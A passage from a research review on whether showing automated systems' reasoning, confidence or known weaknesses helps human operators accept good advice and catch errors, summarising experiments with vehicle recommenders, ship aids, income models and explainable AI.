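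In the second 2025 experiment, students who had the fuller display in the first block of missions did no better than those who started with the simpler one. In the last block, however, students using the fuller display had higher sensitivity than those using the simpler one. People may need practice before they can use a graph of the system's calculations, and they get little in a two-hour session.

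Many people would rather not see the system's reasoning. In another part of both experiments, students could choose the fuller display for each mission at no cost. They did so for 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, and about a fifth of students never chose it. They chose it more often when a mission looked difficult. They did not choose it significantly more often when a wrong choice would cost them more of their bonus, even though the cost threshold implies that high stakes are a good reason to look more closely. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate.

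In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of extra information and recommendations separately. Participants saw no extra information, a medium amount or a lot, and made some decisions with a recommendation and some without. Recommendations made their decisions faster and more accurate, but also made them worse at telling accurate system information from inaccurate information. The extra information improved their choice of vehicle only when they also had a recommendation. Removing the recommendation would therefore not have solved the problem, since it made people look harder at the information but did not improve their choices.

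### Confidence signals move the line

Half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Of every 100 recommendations, 50 were labeled "highly confident", of which 45 were right, and 50 were labeled "somewhat confident", of which 30 were right. These rates matched what the students had learned in training.

Students paid attention to the labels. When the recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected 74 per cent of its wrong recommendations, compared with 64 per cent when it was highly confident. They also accepted fewer right ones, 87 per cent compared with 91, and took almost two seconds longer over correct decisions. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, was about the same for both labels. Students had become more cautious when the recommender was somewhat confident and less cautious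 when it was highly confident, but their sensitivity hadn't improved in either case. Overall, they did no better than students who saw no labels.

Tatasciore and colleagues did not find that combining confidence with reasoning helped students reject wrong recommendations without also rejecting right ones. They had hoped that a label of "somewhat confident" might prompt students to examine the graphs specifically when an error was likely.

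The confidence label was informative but did not help, partly because students relied on it too little when it was high. With the simpler display, they rejected about 5 of the 45 right recommendations labelled "highly confident" and caught only about 3 of the 5 wrong ones. If they had accepted all 50, they would have been right 90 per cent of the time instead of about 86. With the fuller display, overriding these recommendations prevented about as many errors as it caused. This calculation, like the experiment, counts rejecting a right recommendation and accepting a wrong one as equally serious mistakes.

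The usefulness of confidence information also depends on how often low-confidence advice is right. Tatasciore and colleagues recount a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots who received changing confidence information in simulated icing conditions were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. But the system in that experiment was right only 25 per cent of the time when its confidence was low, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting low-confidence advice, and some did. Always rejecting the advice would make things worse when there are two options and the recommender is right 60 per cent of the time. The students also needed evidence from their own reading of the map, which the label could not provide.

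### Experiments in which people caught more errors

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence in favour of rationale displays. Participants supervised a team of unmanned vehicles defending a base, and a software agent recommended one of two plans. The simplest display showed only the plan. A second added the agent's reasoning, as text and as a graphic with wedges representing factors such as speed and coverage. A third also showed uncertainties in the agent's assessment, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

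*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, gives the acceptance and rejection rates. The first row below follows from the gains the review reports.

| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

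Both rates rose in this study, as Chen and colleagues had predicted. Calculated roughly from these averages, sensitivity was about 0.8 with the simplest display and 2.1 with the fullest, and the bias towards agreeing was slightly weaker at the end than at the start. Participants took no longer to decide and reported no more workload.

The accuracy of the displayed information seems especially important in explaining why the graphs in Australia did not do the same. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the display was always accurate, so participants could use it as evidence against the plan. In the Australian task, the graph repeated the recommender's mistake, so a student who trusted it would find good support for the wrong vehicle. Software that has not detected rain cannot list rain among its reasons, so the Australian design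 is probably closer to what operators face when a system misses a fact. Where a system has its facts right but weighs them badly, the 2016 result from Mercado and colleagues may be the better guide.

The participants who saw only the plan also caught just over half of the errors, compared with 72 per cent in the 2024 experiment, so there was more room for improvement. More than half of the total gain came with the third display. A note that fog makes the speed estimate unreliable helps explain the plan and also shows operators which part most needs checking. In that respect it resembles disclosing a specific weakness that affects the case at hand.

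Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, followed up by testing three levels of transparency in another base defence task. In an earlier version from 2016, which Bhaskara describes, all three displays showed the agent's reasoning. The second added the expected outcome, and the third also added the agent's uncertainties and assumptions. This design can test whether the additions help, but not whether showing the reasoning does, because every display included it. Participants accepted correct plans most often with the fullest display, but the 2016 report did not state whether the difference was statistically significant. The US Army laboratory's own summary of this line of research, carried by the trade publication Military Embedded Systems, said that operators with more transparent agents were better at both accepting correct plans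 and rejecting wrong ones.

Showing an agent's reasoning can help operators reject its errors, but adding more information can undo the benefit. In a 2016 experiment by Wright and colleagues, described by Bhaskara, participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw the reason and how old the report of it was. The second group accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than either of the others. All three groups rejected correct suggestions about equally often, so the reason seems to have helped participants detect errors without making them more suspicious in general.

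The age of a report matters because fog may have cleared after six hours. Wright and colleagues thought that it created ambiguity for the participants, who had to judge whether the reason still held. The group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions also reported the lowest trust in the agent, significantly lower than the group that saw the most information. A designer who chose among the three displays by trust rating would have rejected the one that best helped people catch errors.

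### When the display takes the place of a check

At least one experiment found that transparency made error detection worse. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, Bhaskara and others reported in 2021 that participants with a more transparent display for managing unmanned vehicles rejected fewer wrong recommendations, were more biased towards agreeing, and had lower sensitivity, meaning they were worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The other Australian experiments did not show this fall in sensitivity. The pooled analysis of six experiments does not appear to include this one, since all four of the older experiments in it showed a gain in sensitivity.

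Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, measured whether people checked the system's advice, which most of these experiments leave out. Their participants also chose vehicles for missions with an imperfect adviser, but could verify its advice with a calculator by accepting a small penalty. Some decisions had more money at stake than others.

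When the stakes were higher, participants used the calculator more, rejected more of the wrong recommendations and felt that they were working harder. But with the more transparent display, they used the calculator less, their decisions were no more accurate, and they no longer took extra time over high-stakes decisions.

Loft and colleagues count it as a benefit that operators spent less time and made fewer checks. That is reasonable on their task, because checks cost money and they reported no loss of accuracy from transparency. But a calculator gives operators a result that does not depend on the adviser's reasoning, while a rationale display only repeats that reasoning. Operators who skip an independent check because they have seen an explanation are more exposed to any errors the explanation repeats.

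The effect of higher stakes may not be robust. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues raised the stakes in the same way in their first experiment, and students neither caught more errors nor decided more accurately overall. The results may differ because participants in the 2021 experiment could buy a separate check, which gave them a useful way to act on their extra caution.

Some researchers measure whether people comply with the system rather than whether they comply in the right cases. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two experiments on avoiding collisions between ships, which followed up on a finding that people often ignored an aid when it told them to turn left in front of an oncoming ship. Their instructions had taught them to turn right and pass behind. The researchers built this rule into the aid's calculations and explained it in the instructions, and compliance rose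 substantially compared with an earlier experiment. People had performed better when they complied with the earlier aid, so this was probably an improvement. But the aid had changed along with the explanation, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was due to transparency. Higher compliance also does not show whether people would notice a wrong recommendation.

### Why the reviews disagree

Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from this research. Bhaskara found only five studies in 2017. These generally suggested that showing an agent's reasoning improved performance, but that adding further information did not reliably help and sometimes hurt. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) were more positive in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They screened more than 1,500 papers, kept 17 experiments, and saw a promising effect on performance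 and situation awareness without added workload.

Their conclusion about error detection deserves some caution. They say that three of the studies in which people responded to proposals found that people were better at accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones. But when they describe the individual results, they mention separate improvements in acceptance and rejection for only one of the three. For the other two, they mention a higher share of correct decisions overall, which can rise even if people catch no more errors. One of those two appears to be the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, in which, according to Tatasciore and colleagues, participants rejected fewer wrong recommendations. The two descriptions may refer to different comparisons within that experiment, but they can hardly both support the claim that transparency improves error detection.

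The review's 17 experiments covered three kinds of task. In six, participants responded to proposals. In another five, they supervised a running system and stepped in when necessary, which is closer to the job that Bainbridge described. Van de Merwe and colleagues found moderately positive results for supervision as well, including faster responses to events in some studies, though one experiment with nuclear operators found the opposite. In the remaining six, participants only monitored the automation, and the results were unclear. About 70 per cent of the experiments used people who were not experts in the work. The studies reported their statistics too unevenly for the reviewers to combine them into an average.

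Two meta-analyses from 2023, which average results across studies, reached different conclusions. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) supported transparency in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, which Tatasciore and colleagues cite among the reviews linking transparency to more accurate use of automation without added time or workload. Rajabiyazdi (2023) found little evidence for transparency as a general design principle in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a talk based on a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto.

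In an experiment with 24 chemical engineering students, Rajabiyazdi had already found no evidence that presenting a system's rationale improved reliance, trust, workload or performance. The students judged whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing, with help from a machine learning model that displayed the weight of each factor, its decision rules, or both. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

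Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* was stricter than other meta-analyses about what it compared. Rajabiyazdi counted 81 studies in the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues but found no stated basis for comparing them. Rajabiyazdi's own search found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. The experiments differed so much in what they disclosed that Rajabiyazdi grouped them by how many types of information the more transparent condition added. Adding only the agent's reasoning, for example, is a different test from adding reasoning, predictions and uncertainty together. One of the resulting analyses covered ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average.

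That result does not show that transparency does nothing. The analysis used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true benefit differs from study to study and estimates both the average and the spread. When only ten studies are available and they disagree, the average is uncertain, and the analysis may not distinguish a real but moderate benefit from zero. Many experiments had also reported too little data to include. On the other hand, Rajabiyazdi had not yet tested for publication bias. If researchers have been less willing to publish null results, the true average is probably lower than the published studies suggest.

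The choice of studies explains much of the remaining disagreement. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found a reliable benefit with only six experiments because they kept the task and display almost constant, which left less variation to obscure the average. Rajabiyazdi combined different tasks and displays, and so in effect estimated what a designer should expect when adding transparency to a new system. Both results can be correct, because a particular set of bar graphs can help students choose between two vehicles even though the average effect of transparency on an unfamiliar task is still unknown.

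The choice of performance measure matters at least as much. A meta-analysis of task performance may combine correct decisions, fuel consumption and targets found, and a display that only stops people from rejecting good advice will count as evidence for transparency. For operators whose main job is to catch the system's failures, the relevant measure is how often they correctly reject its advice. Across the six pooled experiments, that average did not reliably rise with transparency.

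## Does telling operators where the system is weak change when they override it?

When a system only displays its reasoning, operators have to find its mistakes themselves. Designers can instead tell them how often, where or why the system fails, either once, in a manual or training session, or through a signal attached to each output. Both can change what people do, though not always as intended. People who have heard about a weakness may trust the system more than before. They most clearly get better at catching errors when a signal marks the wrong outputs as doubtful.

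### A disclosed weakness can raise trust

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students at first assumed that the aid was reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who were told why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

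One plausible reason is that an explanation lets the operator treat a mistake as a known exception. Suppose the operator of the unmanned vehicle has heard that its route planner confuses brown water with dirt road. When the planner sends the vehicle into a ford, the operator can attribute the error to the water and keep trusting the planner elsewhere. This is sensible if water is the planner's only problem, but if it also misjudges sand, the explanation may make the operator slower to notice that second flaw. Explaining errors can therefore prevent disuse when the aid is good, but it can encourage misuse when the aid is poor.

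A much larger experiment also found higher trust among people who had heard about a weakness. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 adults in the UK to judge the output of an AI that classifies skin lesions. Each participant assessed 15 cases, each with a photograph of the lesion, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction, and a reliability score. The reliability score measured how familiar that kind of image was to the model. A low reliability score was a reason for caution even if the melanoma score looked decisive. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 but the reliability score was only 11.

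Before they started, everyone read about the system and how to interpret its scores. The researchers then gave five groups different introductions:

- The first group saw no examples.
- The second saw two examples in which the model was confident.
- The third saw two in which it was unconfident.
- The fourth saw one of each.
- The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

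Participants rated each prediction from 0 to 100 on how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. Those who had learned about the weakness rated their trust at 73 on average, compared with 67 in the group that saw no examples. Their accuracy estimates were also about six points higher. No other introduction produced a reliable difference from the group that saw no examples.

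Much of the rise in trust may have come from the examples rather than from admitting the weakness. The fourth group saw the same kind of examples without hearing about the weakness, and its average trust rating was about 71. Comparing it with the group that saw examples and was told about the weakness isolates the effect of the disclosure. The two-point gap in trust between them is well within chance, and the gap of almost three points in accuracy estimates is also within chance.

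It is also unclear whether the higher ratings matched the model's performance better. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the model's actual performance, including its accuracy on the cases each participant had seen. The group told about the weakness and the group without examples differed in how far their trust ratings were from three of these measures, and in how far their accuracy estimates were from four. But in all five groups, average trust was statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy participants had encountered, so no group was obviously too trusting or too suspicious.

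The cases people saw mattered at least as much as the introduction. The researchers had prepared five sets of 15 cases, each set with a different mix of right and wrong predictions. The set accounted for 6.4 per cent of the variation in trust ratings, and the introduction for another 5.4 per cent. For the distance between ratings and actual performance, the shares averaged about 31 and 3 per cent respectively. This second comparison probably overstates how much people learned from the cases, because performance itself differed between sets. Someone who answered 70 every time would have been close to the actual performance in one set and far from it in another.

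Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is not very surprising, since participants never learned which predictions were right. Their answers to the three questions were also highly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so they may have been giving much the same impression three times. Participants could only rate predictions, not accept or reject them, so the experiment cannot show whether people who hear about a weakness override the system more often, less often or in different cases.

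### Telling people how often the system is wrong

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence research project, describes how Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested the effect of disclosing a system's reliability. They used a simulated aid that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. In the real device, a unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friendly soldier whose transponder is not working.

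To judge whether participants relied on the aid too much or too little, the researchers compared their response bias with the best possible one. Let q be the share of unanswered targets that are enemies, and suppose that shooting a friend is k times as bad as sparing an enemy. The standard formula for the best response bias is then

c* = ln[k(1 − q)/q] / d′

Here a negative bias means leaning towards shooting. Suppose a soldier's sensitivity, d′, is 1.5 and both mistakes are equally bad. If two thirds of unanswered targets are enemies, the best bias is −0.46. If four fifths are, it is −0.92, so the soldier should be more willing to shoot. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, the best bias in the second case is zero. Even a soldier with excellent eyesight cannot work out the best bias without knowing q, the share of unanswered targets that are enemies.

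Telling participants the aid's true reliability led to more appropriate trust and reliance. This helped because their decisions depended on knowing it, and they had difficulty estimating it from experience. Bryant gives no figures for the size of the effect, but the result is evidence that disclosing a reliability rate can change decisions as well as opinions.

How the screen shows this information also matters. In a follow-up experiment, participants were better at telling friend from foe when a graphic dimmed and broke up as the aid's reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the target's identification with the aid's reliability than when it showed them separately.

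In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a general statement about reliability did less to protect people from a good system's rare mistakes. The 193 participants used a system that recommended unmanned vehicles. One group heard that the recommender was "only reasonably reliable", and the other that it was "highly reliable" but not perfect. Both descriptions were fair, since the recommender was reliable in 65 per cent of missions for the first group and 90 per cent for the second. Everyone also heard that it could overlook environmental factors or miscalculate their effects. Half of each group saw only the recommender's final scores, and the other half also saw how it had calculated them.

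Participants who saw only the final scores had a lower hit rate with the weak recommender than with the strong one. This difference disappeared among those who also saw the calculations, so the fuller display seems to have kept participants from underusing the weak recommender. But the experiment defined a hit unusually strictly, requiring participants to accept a right recommendation and also say correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better judgements about the information, which the fuller display made easier to check.

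Seeing the calculations did not reduce misuse of the strong recommender. Participants with the fuller display rejected 65 per cent of its wrong advice, compared with 67 per cent among those with the simpler display. With the fuller display, participants rejected 76 per cent of the weak recommender's wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people look less closely at the calculations of a system that is usually right, but they did not track where participants looked. The size of the drop from 76 to 65 per cent is also uncertain, because the strong recommender gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations.

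The experiment also cannot separate the effect of what participants were told from the effect of what they saw. After each of the 120 missions, they learned whether the recommendation had been right, so they had many chances to work out whether their recommender was strong or weak. They rated their trust in the strong one at 3.1 out of 5 and in the weak one at 2.3, but this feedback alone might have produced the difference.

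In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) kept the system the same and varied only what people learned about it. They asked 272 American adults to guess whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. Participants completed ten practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. A control group worked alone. Four other groups saw predictions from a machine learning model that was right 80 per cent of the time, and one of these groups was also told that figure in advance.

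People who knew the figure followed the model more often. Their odds of following it (the number of times they did divided by the number of times they did not) were about 31 per cent higher than those of people who saw only its predictions. The odds rose by a similar amount whether the prediction was right or wrong, although the rise for wrong predictions was not statistically significant. Accuracy hardly changed, at 79.6 per cent compared with 79.0. This looks like a shift in response bias, because people agreed more readily without becoming noticeably better at choosing when to agree.

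That shift was reasonable. People working alone were right 78 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the model, so someone who knew only the two averages should have accepted every prediction. But an organisation that tells its staff a system is wrong one time in five, hoping to make them more vigilant, could make them less vigilant if they had expected more errors. The warning is more likely to work on staff who had expected the system to be perfect.

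### Correcting a mistaken idea of the weakness

Operators may also reject good advice because they wrongly believe the system has a weakness. In the ship-collision task, people who ignored advice to turn left may have thought the aid did not account for the rule about passing behind. The first experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* used an aid that did account for the rule, and the 72 students who took part knew this.

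Participants accepted 61 per cent of correct advice to turn left, compared with 48 per cent in an earlier experiment without this change. They also accepted less of the aid's wrong advice, 68 per cent compared with 85 per cent. If the explanation caused both differences, it had the effect that advocates of transparency hope for.

But there are good reasons for doubt. The students accepted 72 per cent of correct advice to turn, only slightly more than the share of wrong advice they accepted. Each student received only four wrong recommendations. The change in the aid itself could also be the cause. The article is inconsistent about whether safety improved. It first attributes safer manoeuvres to the explanation, but its general discussion says that ships passed no farther apart than in the earlier experiment.

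### Signals that change from case to case

Operators who are told in advance about a system's weaknesses must still work out when those weaknesses matter. A signal attached to each output can help them do this. A simple version is a graded alarm, which might announce a "warning" when the evidence of a fault is strong and a "caution" when it is weak, rather than make the same sound for both.

Suppose an ungraded alarm sounds 110 times, but only 10 of those alarms signal real faults. Each alarm then has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If missing a fault is nine times as bad as responding needlessly, responding is worthwhile only when that chance is above 10 per cent, so the operator should ignore every alarm. Now suppose a graded version announces 30 of these events as warnings, including 9 of the real faults, and the other 80 as cautions. A warning has a 30 per cent chance of being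 real and a caution about a 1 per cent chance, so the operator should respond to every warning and ignore every caution. The system detects no more faults than before, but the operator now responds to 9 of the 10 real faults instead of none, missing only the one announced as a caution.

Operators can decide whether to override from a confidence label alone only if the label moves the probability that the system is wrong across their threshold for overriding. This happened in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, where low-confidence advice was usually wrong. Because pilots could simply reject all such advice, the experiment is weak evidence on whether a confidence signal helps people examine doubtful cases.

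Low-confidence advice is often still more likely right than wrong. This was so for the students who chose unmanned vehicles, and there the labels changed only how cautious they were. The second experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* found even less. Half of its 56 students saw a percentage for the ship aid's confidence in each recommendation, and the other half saw only the recommendation. The confidence figures followed the difficulty of the problem:

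| Problem | Displayed confidence | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 |

Students who saw these figures followed 75 per cent of the recommendations to turn, compared with 72 per cent for those who did not. They accepted 61 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and seeing them had no clear effect on trust or safety. But the study had few participants, and each received only eight wrong recommendations, so a moderate effect on error detection in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

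The confidence ratings shown on the screen may have been too similar to be useful. The aid's accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 per cent, but the ratings ranged only from 65 to 80. A student who took a rating of 78 per cent literally would have expected about one mistake in five on problems where the aid made none. On hard problems, the aid was still right more often than not, so even a student who knew its exact accuracy needed other evidence to decide which recommendations to reject.

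Students could probably also see which problems were difficult. Across both groups, they followed 81 per cent of recommendations on easy problems, 73 per cent on moderate ones and 64 per cent on hard ones. A signal is unlikely to change much if people have already noticed what it indicates. It is unclear whether they were right to follow the aid less on hard problems, since their own judgement was presumably worse on those too.

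Some earlier studies, including a few with drivers, found benefits from confidence signals, so the null result does not settle the question. It is consistent, however, with Bartlett and McCarley's finding that changing the format in which an aid expressed its judgement had no effect on how much people depended on it. Drawing on their work, *Transparent systems, opaque results* also reports that people depend more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement justifies. This may limit the benefit of signalling high confidence, because the best response to "highly confident" is often to accept the advice without further thought, and people seem reluctant to do that.

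### When the system is confident and wrong

A confidence signal can itself be wrong, and Behzad and colleagues built this problem into their income experiment. Two groups saw a signal with each prediction, and for one group it was the model's own confidence. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and its confidence was the average probability that the trees gave to the predicted answer.

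The other group saw how accurate the model was for similar people. The researchers calculated this figure by training a separate decision tree to predict where the model would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into small groups by features such as age and occupation, and the screen showed how often the model had been right about that group. A participant might read, for example, that the model was right 80 per cent of the time overall and 82.5 per cent of the time for similar people. This comes close to disclosing where the system is weak, although the screen did not show what made those cases difficult.

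Of the 40 predictions, 8 were wrong. The researchers chose the cases so that both signals were below 80 per cent for half of the errors, which was a fair warning, and above 80 per cent for the other half, which was misleading. The table shows estimates of how often people followed the model, calculated from the study's regression models for a participant of average age who got seven or eight of the ten practice cases right.

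| What participants saw | Followed right predictions | Followed wrong predictions with a high signal | Followed wrong predictions with a low signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 93% | 84% | 63% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| Prediction and confidence | 96% | 94% | 51% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 97% | 91% | 48% |

When either signal was low, people who saw it followed fewer wrong predictions than people who saw the prediction alone. When it was high, they followed more right predictions, but also more wrong ones. These differences were all statistically significant. Behzad and colleagues argue that showing the accuracy for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than showing confidence, because it led people to follow somewhat fewer wrong predictions. But the difference between the two signals could be due to chance, and the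 group that saw confidence scored slightly higher overall, at 82.5 per cent compared with 81.5.

Both scores were higher than those of people working alone (78 per cent) and the model alone (80 per cent). Yet people with a signal did not catch significantly more errors in total. By the estimates in the table, people caught about two of the eight errors whether they saw only the model's predictions or its confidence as well. Those who saw its confidence caught more of the errors marked as doubtful but missed more of the others. They scored better almost entirely because they accepted more correct predictions, as with most of the rationale displays.

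The researchers chose the even split between fair and misleading signals, and a different split would give a different result. Suppose people responded as they did here, but the signal was low for seven of the eight errors. Those who saw the model's confidence would then catch about 3.5 errors, compared with 2.8 for those who saw only predictions. If the signal was low for just one of the eight, they would catch about 0.9, compared with 1.5. These estimates are rough, because people who often saw confident mistakes might learn to discount the signal. Still, they suggest that designers should find out how often the system is confidently wrong before displaying its confidence.

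That may be hard to find out in advance. The separate tree could tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones with only 66 per cent accuracy. This was the best the researchers achieved, even with a large set of cases with known answers from the same state and year as those in the experiment. A system that meets conditions its designers did not foresee has no such record, and its estimate of its own reliability may fail along with its predictions.

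### Which disclosures changed overrides?

Behzad and colleagues also asked participants how far they trusted the model to make useful suggestions and whether they thought it knew its own limitations. The groups' answers did not differ significantly, although their overrides did, so a designer who relied on the questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the signals made no difference.

People who trust a system more tend to follow it more, but the connection is loose. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45 in the first experiment, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two halves of the second. Trust accounted for about 20 to 45 per cent of the variation in how often people complied. Participants rated their trust at the end, so some of the correlation may reflect people describing what they had just done. The article also cites a meta-analysis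 by Patton and Wickens, which found no significant correlation across studies between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it. Changes in a system's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as they affected dependence.

The best evidence that disclosure changes overrides comes from signals that distinguish one case from another, as in the income experiment. A stated reliability figure also led to more appropriate reliance in the combat task, where people needed the number to decide how readily to shoot, but in the income task it mostly made people agree with the aid more often. Explaining why an aid might err increased reliance whether or not that reliance was warranted. The warning about altered skin photographs came with higher ratings, but its effect on decisions is unknown. The confidence percentages in the ship task had no clear effect on ratings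 or decisions.

None of these experiments quite tested the most promising form of disclosure, naming a weakness that operators can recognise when they meet it. To test this, researchers would need to tell one group that the route planner misjudges flooded ground, tell another nothing, and compare their overrides on flooded and dry routes. If the disclosure works as intended, the informed group should reject more bad routes on flooded ground without rejecting more good routes elsewhere. Average trust ratings, and even average override rates, could stay the same while this happened.

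## Why can transparency raise acceptance without improving error detection, and what helps?

Operators who see more of a system's reasoning usually accept more of its good advice, but often catch no more of its mistakes. There are four main explanations. Operators may find a rationale convincing whether or not it is right. Checking takes effort, which seems wasted when the system is nearly always right. Extra information may distract operators from the clue that matters. And most displays give the system's own account of a case, which may contain the same mistake as its advice. All four could be true at once, but they call for different remedies.

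### Explanations can make wrong answers convincing

Much of the early evidence comes from explainable AI, a field that tries to make machine learning outputs understandable. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. In a third task, people answered reasoning questions from law school admission tests, and a researcher had written a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones.

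Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they saw highlights as well. These averages combine two opposite effects, because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong.

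One-sided highlights seem a more likely explanation for this than laziness. If a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, and the AI highlights only the praise, a reader may stop reading there. Participants had reason to make an effort on the reviews. They found out after each one whether they had been right, and they earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90 per cent right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

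In a pilot study, highlighting words that supported the opposite verdict as well as the AI's made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it was less helpful when the AI was right. The main experiment therefore included a design that highlighted both sides only when the AI was unsure. People using this design were no more accurate than people shown only the AI's confidence, even when a person rather than the AI chose the highlights.

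*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar asymmetry when people saw a model's top two answers. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, seeing its answers made people much more accurate on the 46 it got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong. People who instead worked on smaller parts of each question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this asymmetry. So wrong answers from newer models can still sway people, and showing an alternative alongside them may not be enough to prevent this.

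Some explanations do make people more suspicious. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on judging tutors' feedback, cites research in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable. It also reports that people are more likely to question a decision when the written and visual explanations for it conflict. The contradiction gives them a reason to check again that they would not get from a coherent argument for the wrong answer.

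### Checking has to be worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they gain by checking. On this view, an explanation would help people catch errors only if it made checking much easier than doing the task themselves.

One experiment tested this with mazes that had four exits, only one of which was right. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

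On small and medium mazes, showing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. On the largest mazes, 50 squares across, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. Small mazes are so easy to solve that the path saves almost no effort. In a large maze, following a line to see whether it hits a wall is much easier than searching for the way out. But when the researchers gave the same path as written directions, people accepted about as many wrong exits as those who got no explanation.

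People also checked more when correct answers paid more. In another experiment, 114 participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. If the AI is wrong one time in five and a check always reveals the right exit, checking is worth an average of 0.2 cents per maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. Participants accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate. Higher stakes did not have this effect on the students choosing unmanned vehicles.

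Checking a more accurate system is less rewarding because the same effort finds fewer errors. An operator who checks 100 cases will find about 20 errors if the system is wrong one time in five, but only about one if it is wrong one time in a hundred. This may be why people caught a smaller share of the strong vehicle recommender's errors than of the weak one's.

In a small follow-up, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the errors obvious by turning the path blue where it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this display accepted a wrong exit, which suggests that people will reject an error once they can see it. But the display could mark the errors only because the researchers already knew where they were. A designer with software that reliably detects such errors could have it block the output instead.

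Showing more of a solution can make it easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and fewer still when they saw all of it. The effort of checking an explanation therefore depends less on its length than on how quickly a person can find the faulty step.

### Extra information can hide the clue

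Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Everyone in a given experiment saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the formula behind each prediction, which added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, while others saw a "black box" without it. The model used two facts about each apartment for some participants and eight for others.

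The important test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because the second and third bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who saw the formula could have worked this out, but they corrected the price less than people who did not see the formula. Those who saw the two-part formula were also the best at predicting the model's prices, but this understanding did not help them correct its error.

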